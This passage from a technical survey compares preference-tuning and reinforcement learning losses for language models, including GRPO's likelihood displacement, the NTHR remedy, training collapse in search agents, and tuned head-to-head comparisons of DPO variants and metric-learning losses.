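Sampling fresh responses from the model should weaken the squeezing effect. The effect is strongest when training pushes down improbable tokens, and a response the model has just written consists mostly of probable ones. Fresh sampling also avoids pushing down the same text repeatedly. Five epochs on a fixed dataset push each rejected response down five times, but a model that generates new samples will rarely write a response that has become improbable.

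The protection is incomplete. If the model puts 1% of its probability on poor tokens at every position, a 300-token response will contain three of them on average, and the push on those tokens will be nearly full strength.

Sampling both answers from the same model could make entanglement worse. Such answers tend to share their opening, style and much of their reasoning, so their gradients may be more alike than those of answers from different models. This is consistent with the refusal experiment by Razin and colleagues, in which only the models' own responses did damage.

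### GRPO and groups without a contrast

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) provides a test, because it always trains on fresh samples. It is a reinforcement learning method from DeepSeek's 2024 work on mathematical reasoning. For each question, the model writes a group of answers, and each answer gets a reward, often 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. GRPO then computes an advantage for each answer:

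$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{s}$$

Here $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training raises the probability of every token in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it in answers with a negative one. A clipping rule removes the incentive to change a token's probability too far at once.

*On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) shows that with rewards of 1 and 0, this amounts to a preference loss between correct and incorrect answers. For a group of eight, the advantages are as follows.

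| Correct answers | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each incorrect answer | Total pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 2.65 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 4.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 |

In GRPO, the total push on incorrect answers equals the total pull on correct ones, as in DPO. Unlike InfoNCE, GRPO gives every incorrect answer in a group the same weight, whether it is nearly correct or nonsense.

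In GRPO, a group of answers produces no gradient if they all get the same score. A group of eight correct answers is like an easy triplet that the model has already solved. If a model solves a question 90% of the time, 43% of its groups of eight will be entirely correct. A group of eight incorrect answers has no counterpart in the logistic triplet loss, which gives the largest weight to the triplets that the model gets most wrong, whereas GRPO gets no gradient from questions that the model never solves. When Deng, Ren and colleagues sampled answers to 100 questions from the AIME mathematics competition, only 57 had both correct and incorrect answers.

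### Lazy Likelihood Displacement

Deng, Ren and colleagues found that correct answers can lose probability under GRPO too. They call this Lazy Likelihood Displacement and say that it occurs for a question $x$ and a correct answer $y^+$ when

$$\log \pi_{\text{after}}(y^+ \mid x) < \log \pi_{\text{before}}(y^+ \mid x) + \varepsilon$$

for a small constant $\varepsilon \ge 0$. The definition is broader than that of ordinary likelihood displacement, because it includes correct answers that gain only a little.

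To measure it, they had three small models write eight answers to each question and kept the questions that had both correct and incorrect answers. For each question, they made one GRPO update, recorded the average change in the log-probability of the correct answers, and reset the model before the next question. The change can't come from stale data or from other questions, since the model had just written the answers and trained on nothing else.

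Deng, Ren and colleagues found that training a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model made the correct answers less likely on a substantial share of questions. With two Qwen models, many correct answers became only slightly more likely. When the researchers removed the part of training that makes incorrect answers less likely, the probability of correct answers mostly rose much more, and several times more on the worst questions.

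Removing the push altogether isn't a good remedy, though. On some questions, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's correct answers gained less probability without it. After full training, the same model averaged 39.8% on five mathematics benchmarks without the push and 41.1% with it.

The worst questions had incorrect answers that were nearly right, or right but in the wrong format. One question was how many odd primes there are below 30. An incorrect answer lists all ten primes but omits 29 when picking out the odd ones, so it gives 8 instead of 9. GRPO penalises the correct list of primes as heavily as the omission.

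### Sparing the tokens that do the damage

Their remedy, negative token hidden reward (NTHR), lowers the penalty on selected tokens of incorrect answers. It scores each token by summing the dot products of its hidden state with those of all the tokens in the correct answers, weighted by how similar the model's prediction errors are at the two positions. A high score means that penalizing the token is likely to make the correct answers less probable too. If the score exceeds a threshold, which depends on how strongly the correct answers support one another, NTHR multiplies the token's penalty by a factor below one.

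For each of two models, a related score for whole questions identified at least half of the ten worst-affected questions, compared with about a fifth expected by chance. In the one-update test, with the factor set to zero, NTHR improved the change in the correct answers' probability on every question. Sparing the same number of random tokens helped much less.

The next table shows average scores on five mathematics benchmarks after full training.

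| Model | Before | GRPO | GRPO with NTHR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 9.5 | 11.7 | 12.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 23.1 | 27.0 | 28.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 19.1 | 41.1 | 41.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, harder training data | 19.1 | 37.8 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 31.4 | 33.9 | 36.3 |

NTHR has the higher average every time, but small benchmarks heavily influence these averages. The 3-billion-parameter model's gain comes entirely from AMC, a competition set where its score rose from 35.0% to 47.5%. Scores on AMC move in steps of 2.5 points, so the increase is probably five questions. On MATH500, which has 500 questions, the same model dropped by a point, and across the five rows NTHR was ahead three times and behind twice. The evidence that NTHR protects the probability of correct answers is much better than the evidence that it improves performance at mathematics.

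NTHR does the opposite of hard-negative mining, because it spares the parts of a negative that are most similar to the positives. This makes sense if those parts are correct, like the list of primes, which is in effect a false negative inside an incorrect answer.

### Search agents

A follow-up by Deng, Li and colleagues, *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025, revised 2026), studied models that query a search engine before they answer. GRPO training broke down within 300 steps on four Qwen2.5 models of 3 and 7 billion parameters, and the reward dropped to zero.

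In one run, the probability of correct answers stayed flat at first, then fell slowly between training steps 60 and 120 while the reward was still rising. After that, the probability fell steeply and the gradients exploded. By training step 140, about 60% of incorrect answers began with a search that found the same documents as a correct answer's search. GRPO penalised these good searches along with the wrong conclusions, and the probability of the first search fell faster than that of the answer's next step.

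To prevent this, Deng, Li and colleagues add a penalty when a response has a non-negative advantage but a search or an answer in it has become less probable than when the model wrote it. The penalty applies only to the tokens that lost probability. It is much like DPOP's, but it compares probabilities with those of a recent copy of the model instead of the reference model. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers, averaged over seven question-answering datasets.

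| Model | GRPO | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 31.2 | 36.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 33.6 | 44.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.0 | 48.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 39.6 | 48.3 |

A variant that protects the final answer less, and so encourages more searching, raised the first model's score to 44.0%. The GRPO scores come from an earlier paper and from the best checkpoint before the breakdown, so part of the gain is that training could continue. The result also does not prove that falling probabilities cause the breakdown, since a penalty on moving away from a recent model might stabilise training for other reasons.

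### Less squeezing, but still entanglement

In these runs, the model's predictions became much less certain before the breakdown, whereas squeezing would make them more certain by concentrating probability on the top choices. Wang, Wang and colleagues found a second hint. Under DPO, the push on rejected responses eventually moved the model towards its final answers on unfamiliar prompts, as squeezing might. Under GRPO and the older reinforcement learning method PPO, which also uses fresh samples, the push moved the model away from its final answers throughout. The researchers think this keeps the model exploring alternatives. One of their modified versions of GRPO strengthens the push as more groups become entirely correct. The modified versions scored higher than plain GRPO on function calling, customer service and mathematics.

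Fresh sampling therefore seems to reduce squeezing without removing entanglement. The size of the reduction is unknown, because none of these studies tracked the probability of good answers while training the same model with the same loss, once on fresh responses and once on fixed ones.

Deng, Li and colleagues describe PPO as comparatively stable on the same kind of search task, which supports this reading. Both methods train on fresh samples, but PPO estimates a separate advantage for each token, so it can reward a good search even when the final answer is wrong.

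## Whether new losses beat old ones after equal tuning

The tuning view predicts that most of the advantage of new losses over older ones will disappear once both are tuned equally. In both fields, independent researchers have rerun old and new losses under equal conditions, and most of the reported gains shrank or disappeared.

### Metric learning's exaggerated progress

By 2019, many metric learning papers claimed to have more than doubled the accuracy of the contrastive loss. Musgrave and colleagues traced much of this gain to unequal comparisons. One widely cited 2017 paper used the ResNet50 network but compared its results with those of methods that used GoogleNet. Before any metric learning, ResNet50 already finds the right bird species in 48.7% of searches, and GoogleNet in 41.1%. Papers also differed in embedding size and in how they cropped training photos. One group noted in its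 code that freezing part of its network added two points, but didn't mention the freezing in its paper.

Most papers had no validation set. Researchers checked accuracy on the test classes throughout training and reported the best value, so they were tuning on the test data.

The older losses were also poorly implemented. Some of their low scores seem to come from a 2016 paper that set the triplet margin to 1, although the best value is usually around 0.1. The paper also used only one triplet for every three photos in a batch, which is about ten of the 2,688 possible triplets in a batch with four photos from each of eight classes. Most later papers copied the low scores instead of rerunning the losses.

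Musgrave and colleagues trained the same network with 13 losses on photos of birds, cars and products. They tuned each loss's own settings, such as the margin, with 50 rounds of Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to choose what to try next. In each round they ran four-fold cross-validation on half of the classes, training on three quarters of these classes and measuring accuracy on the remaining quarter, with each quarter held out once. They then tested the best settings on the other half of the classes and averaged ten runs. The table shows Recall@1.

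| Loss | Year | Birds | Cars | Products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2006 | 68.1 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Triplet | 2006 | 64.2 | 79.1 | 72.7 |
| N-pair (InfoNCE) | 2016 | 66.6 | 81.0 | 74.2 |
| Margin-based | 2017 | 63.6 | 81.2 | 71.0 |
| CosFace | 2018 | 67.3 | 85.5 | 75.8 |
| ArcFace | 2019 | 67.5 | 85.4 | 76.2 |
| SoftTriple | 2019 | 67.3 | 84.5 | 76.1 |

The contrastive loss has the best score on birds and is within four points of the best on the other two datasets. The losses do differ, since most of the confidence intervals extend only about half a point either way, but the differences are much smaller than the published claims. In their own tests on the products dataset, Wu and colleagues found the margin-based loss 12 points ahead of the best contrastive result. In Musgrave and colleagues' tests it is two points behind, although they ran it without the distance-weighted sampling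 that Wu and colleagues recommend.

Equal conditions can still favour some losses. Musgrave and colleagues used batches of 32 photos for every loss. When they repeated the bird experiment with batches of 256, FastAP, which had been among the worst losses, performed about as well as the rest.

### What Recall@1 leaves out

Recall@1 is the field's usual measure, but it depends only on the first search result. Musgrave and colleagues drew three sets of points that all score nearly 100% on it, even though the classes are much further apart in one set than in another.

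They prefer a measure called MAP@R. If the collection contains $R$ other photos of the right species, it looks at the $R$ nearest results:

$$\text{MAP@R} = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{i=1}^{R} P(i)$$

Here $P(i)$ is the share of correct photos among the first $i$ results if the $i$-th result is correct, and zero otherwise. The two measures compare as follows for $R = 10$.

| Correct results among the first ten | Recall@1 | MAP@R |
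|---|---|---|
| Only the 1st | 100 | 10 |
| The 1st and 10th | 100 | 12 |
| The 1st and 2nd | 100 | 20 |
| All ten | 100 | 100 |

On birds, the contrastive loss scores 68.1 on Recall@1 but only 26.5 on MAP@R, so retrieving one image of the right species is much easier than retrieving them all. The newer losses barely improve on it even by the stricter measure, where the best score is 26.7, for CosFace.

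### Eight preference losses in one pipeline

*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison for preference tuning. Four of its losses (DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO) are pairwise, meaning they depend only on the difference between the two responses' scores. The other four (APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT) are pointwise, with separate terms for the preferred and the rejected response, though Cal-DPO also keeps DPO's difference term.

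ORPO and ASFT score a response by its odds, $p/(1-p)$, without a reference model, and normally combine SFT and preference tuning in a single stage. Gorbatovski and colleagues ran SFT as a separate first stage, as with the other losses. With Llama 3.1 8B, this raised ORPO's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 14.8% to 24.1%, close to DPO's 23.4%. They also added a $\beta$ to both losses, and tuning it added a further 3.5 points for ORPO and 8.3 for ASFT.

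For the main comparison, they trained Llama and Mistral models on UltraChat conversations and then on UltraFeedback pairs. They also compared the losses on summarizing Reddit posts (TL;DR) and, with Qwen2.5 models, on mathematics. For each loss they tried at least six values of $\beta$ and usually three or four learning rates, though they tried only one learning rate for SimPO with Llama 3.1 8B. The next table shows the best result for each loss. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are length-adjusted, and the mathematics figures are averages over six tests.

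| Loss | TL;DR, 3B | AlpacaEval 2, 3B | AlpacaEval 2, 8B | Arena-Hard, 8B | Maths, 7B | Maths, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 35.6 | 5.0 | 10.3 | 2.6 | 22.2 | 24.0 |
| DPO | 91.2 | 11.4 | 26.8 | 19.0 | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| IPO | 91.4 | 11.2 | 28.2 | 19.1 | 30.0 | 32.3 |
| SimPO | 91.6 | 10.6 | 27.7 | 21.5 | 28.9 | 31.5 |
| ORPO | 90.2 | 10.7 | 28.3 | 20.9 | 29.7 | 32.8 |
| APO-Zero | 92.6 | 10.4 | 23.2 | 17.3 | 28.4 | 30.8 |
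| NCA | 91.8 | 10.3 | 23.2 | 15.1 | 28.6 | 30.8 |
| Cal-DPO | 91.4 | 10.6 | 23.2 | 15.2 | 29.4 | 31.0 |
| ASFT | 87.2 | 10.6 | 20.8 | 13.5 | 29.0 | 30.8 |

No loss clearly beats DPO. With the 8B model, ORPO leads by 1.4 points on AlpacaEval 2, but this is small relative to the standard error of about 0.8 on each score, and averaging each loss's three best settings eliminates the lead.

With the 8B model, the pairwise losses beat the pointwise ones on every benchmark. Of the 70 ways to divide the eight losses into two groups of four, none gives a larger difference than this one, so the p-value is 1/70, or 0.014. The same separation appeared with Mistral 7B, though SimPO was only 0.6 points ahead of Cal-DPO on AlpacaEval 2. In mathematics, it appeared with the 14B model but not with the 7B one.

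IPO's history resembles that of the triplet loss with a margin of 1. Meng and colleagues found SimPO almost ten points ahead of IPO on AlpacaEval 2 with the Mistral-7B base model. But in the later sweep by Gorbatovski and colleagues, IPO reached 24.5% and SimPO 23.1%.

### Why pointwise losses might fall behind

Gorbatovski and colleagues think the gap between the two types of loss depends on how difficult the task is for the model. Reddit summaries are easy even for the 3B model, while UltraFeedback's varied prompts are too hard for it. The two types of loss score about the same in both cases but differ at intermediate difficulty.

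They note that a model may give all responses to one prompt high scores and all responses to another low ones. This prompt-specific bias doesn't affect a pairwise loss, but a pointwise loss pushes the model to remove it. Suppose the preferred response has a score of 3 and the rejected one a score of 1. The pairwise logistic loss is 0.13, while ASFT's loss is 1.36 because it penalises the rejected response's positive score. Lowering both scores by 2 cuts ASFT's loss to 0.63 and leaves the pairwise loss unchanged, although the ranking was already correct. Their explanation is that pointwise losses use up capacity on such shifts that the model could have used on pairs it still ranks wrongly.

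To test this, they trained tiny networks to rank pairs of numbers, and for half of the prompts they added 0.9 to both numbers. With three units in the hidden layer, the pairwise losses ranked clearly more pairs correctly than the others. With one unit the difference was slight, and with more than four it disappeared. Without the added 0.9, all the losses did equally well.

The toy experiment reproduces the pattern, but Gorbatovski and colleagues have no separate measure of difficulty for the real tasks. They infer that a task is intermediate in difficulty largely from the gap they want to explain. Measurements on the trained models give their explanation some support, since the pairwise losses left more prompt-specific bias in the 8B model, but results for the 3B model were mixed.

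If the explanation is right, DPO benefits from having a loss that doesn't change when both scores shift by the same amount. But this property also allows both responses to lose probability together.

Metric learning has no parallel result. The contrastive loss, which limits each distance separately, beat the triplet loss on all three datasets. The margin-based loss also limits each distance separately but beat the triplet loss only on cars, so neither type of loss has a consistent advantage for embeddings.

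### Other comparisons of preference losses

In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with DPO and 19 variants, five times each, on pairs of the model's own answers to arithmetic problems. After correction for the number of comparisons, no variant was significantly better than DPO, and only SimPO was significantly worse. The table gives selected GSM8K scores.

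| Loss | Average score | Difference from DPO |
|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9 | +4.1 |
| DPOP | 53.6 | +3.9 |
| SPPO | 52.6 | +2.8 |
| IPO | 52.4 | +2.6 |
| Cal-DPO | 52.2 | +2.4 |
| CPO | 51.4 | +1.7 |
| DPO | 49.8 | – |
| SimPO | 38.2 | −11.5 |

Li concludes that developers can safely use plain DPO, but the test is too weak to support this. With five runs per loss and such a strict threshold, even a 4.1-point lead doesn't count as significant. Each of the top six variants limits the reward gap or supports the preferred response's own probability. On the mechanism view, such losses should do well in arithmetic, where few answers are correct. In a separate set of runs, however, SFT alone scored 54.4%, so the advantage may come from training more directly on correct answers.

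SimPO's poor result is probably due to its settings. Li used a $\beta$ of 0.1 and a margin of 0.5, while Meng and colleagues recommend a $\beta$ of at least 2. With Li's values, a pair's weight drops to one half only when the preferred response's average log-probability exceeds the other's by 5 nats per token, so the loss practically never saturates.

With a 7-billion-parameter model, SimPO came first at 85.8%, ahead of DPO at 83.9% and SFT at 76.4%. SimPO's lead over SFT shrinks from 9.4 points to about 0.6 if the grader accepts answers in any format, so much of this ranking reflects formatting.

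Even losses with the same basic form can give very different results. *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (2025) reduces preference losses to a standard form and places SimPO and ORPO in the same class, but ORPO came first and SimPO last in Li's ranking of the 20 variants. Settings and extra terms, such as ORPO's SFT term, evidently matter more here than the class of loss.

*RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) compares 17 methods after equal tuning, with three values tried for each of three settings. On summaries and chat replies from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, DPO, IPO, GRPO and some simpler methods were among the best. The paper's version of DPO collects new preferences during training, so the result may not hold for fixed datasets.

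A poorly chosen $\beta$ can make almost any new loss look good next to DPO. *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025) tested models of up to about a billion parameters. DPO's win rate against the starting model fell from about 44.7% to 11.8% at $\beta = 0.01$, but reached 51.4% at 0.05. Gorbatovski and colleagues got their best DPO result with Llama 3.1 8B at 0.003, so developers can't copy the value from one model to another. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (Mahadik and Golebiowski, 2026) tested a dense grid of settings on models of several sizes, and likewise concludes that developers need to tune DPO for each model, dataset and evaluation.

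A loss that needs less tuning also saves work, even if its best score is no higher than DPO's, and comparing only the best scores can hide this advantage. For example, MMPO, the method proposed in the 2025 paper, gave similar results across its settings.

### Whether protecting the preferred response helps

Pointwise losses score lower even though they penalise a joint fall in the two responses' probabilities. Under the mechanism view, that penalty should produce better models, so the lower scores suggest that preventing likelihood displacement doesn't necessarily improve a chat model.

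But the tuned versions may have provided little protection. NCA did best with Llama 3.1 8B at $\beta = 0.0003$. Suppose the preferred response's log-probability has fallen by 100 nats and the rejected one's by 300. NCA's formula then gives the preferred response's gradient only 1.09 times the weight of the rejected one's, well below the 1.5 needed in the running example. At the same $\beta$, Cal-DPO's target for the preferred response's log-probability is 1,667 nats above its reference value. Most responses can't reach that target because a log-probability can't exceed zero. Cal-DPO therefore raises the preferred response's log-probability and lowers the rejected one's with nearly equal weight, much as DPO does.

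For NCA, the sweep also covered values of $\beta$ up to 0.05, where the protection starts much sooner, and none of them gave a better score. This is some evidence against protection, but a larger $\beta$ also keeps the whole model closer to its reference, and the sweep can't separate the two effects.

The evidence against a heavy SFT term is more direct. When Gorbatovski and colleagues kept ORPO's SFT term after a separate SFT stage, ORPO's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 13.4%, compared with 24.1% without the term. The SFT term had at least as much weight as the preference term, so a lower weight might do less harm.

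Chat benchmarks may understate the value of these remedies because they miss the cases where displacement is harmful. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard mostly contain ordinary requests, for which the lost probability may go to an equally good paraphrase. The drop in refusals that Razin and colleagues found could leave both scores unchanged. Gorbatovski and colleagues ran no safety tests, so their results don't show whether the remedies help preserve refusals.

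Their math results do count against it, because displacement should be harmful in mathematics too. With the 14B model, Cal-DPO scored slightly higher than DPO on the easy GSM8K problems (87.6% to 87.3%) but 3.5 points lower on the harder MATH500. The protective losses scored better in Li's arithmetic tests, but Li didn't tune each loss separately.

### Ranking accuracy and the reward gap

Developers can also track the reward gap and ranking accuracy during training, but neither is a good guide to answer quality. The reward gap can widen while the preferred response becomes less likely. Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which the tuned model gives the preferred response at least as much probability as the rejected one. It seems more relevant because it uses the model's actual probabilities rather than their change from the reference model.

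*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) reports ranking accuracy below 60% for most of the preference-tuned models tested. On the AlpacaFarm dataset, Zephyr-7B, which was tuned with DPO, ranked 42% of pairs correctly by total log-probability and 54% by average log-probability per token. The 42% figure is probably below half because preferred responses tend to be longer, which lowers their total log-probability.

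They also worked out what perfect training would achieve. If a share $a$ of people prefer $y_w$, the ideal model satisfies

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\left(\frac{a}{1-a}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With $a = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.1$, training multiplies the odds by $4^{10}$, or about a million. This corrects the order of any pair in which the reference model favours the rejected response by less than 13.9 nats. By this calculation, Zephyr's ranking accuracy on total log-probabilities should be about 99%.

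In practice, training stops far short of this. When Chen, Malladi and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B with DPO, the model had corrected fewer than 10% of the training pairs it initially ranked wrongly by the time its validation loss was lowest. The loss can fall a long way without changing the ranking. If the reference model favours the rejected response by $c$ nats, the trained model ranks the pair correctly only once the pair's loss falls below $-\log \sigma(\beta c)$. The loss starts at 0.69, and at $\beta = 0.1$ it must fall below 0.31 when $c = 10$ and below 0.018 when $c = 40$.

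Higher ranking accuracy doesn't reliably lead to better answers either. Early in the training of Pythia-2.8B, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together. Later, as the model moved further from its reference, ranking accuracy and test loss kept improving but the win rate fell. Chen, Malladi and colleagues suspect that widening the gap between preferred and rejected answers too far damages the writing ability the model had before preference tuning.

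Later results are mixed. HyPO improved both ranking accuracy and answers. With SimPO, ranking accuracy kept rising at large margins, but the answers got worse. In Chittepu and colleagues' work, the method with the highest ranking accuracy didn't produce the best answers.

Recall@1 is a crude measure, but it tests an embedding model on its intended task, ranking the photos in a collection. Ranking the two responses in a preference pair is a less direct test of a chat model, because the model has to write its own response, which is rarely either of those two.
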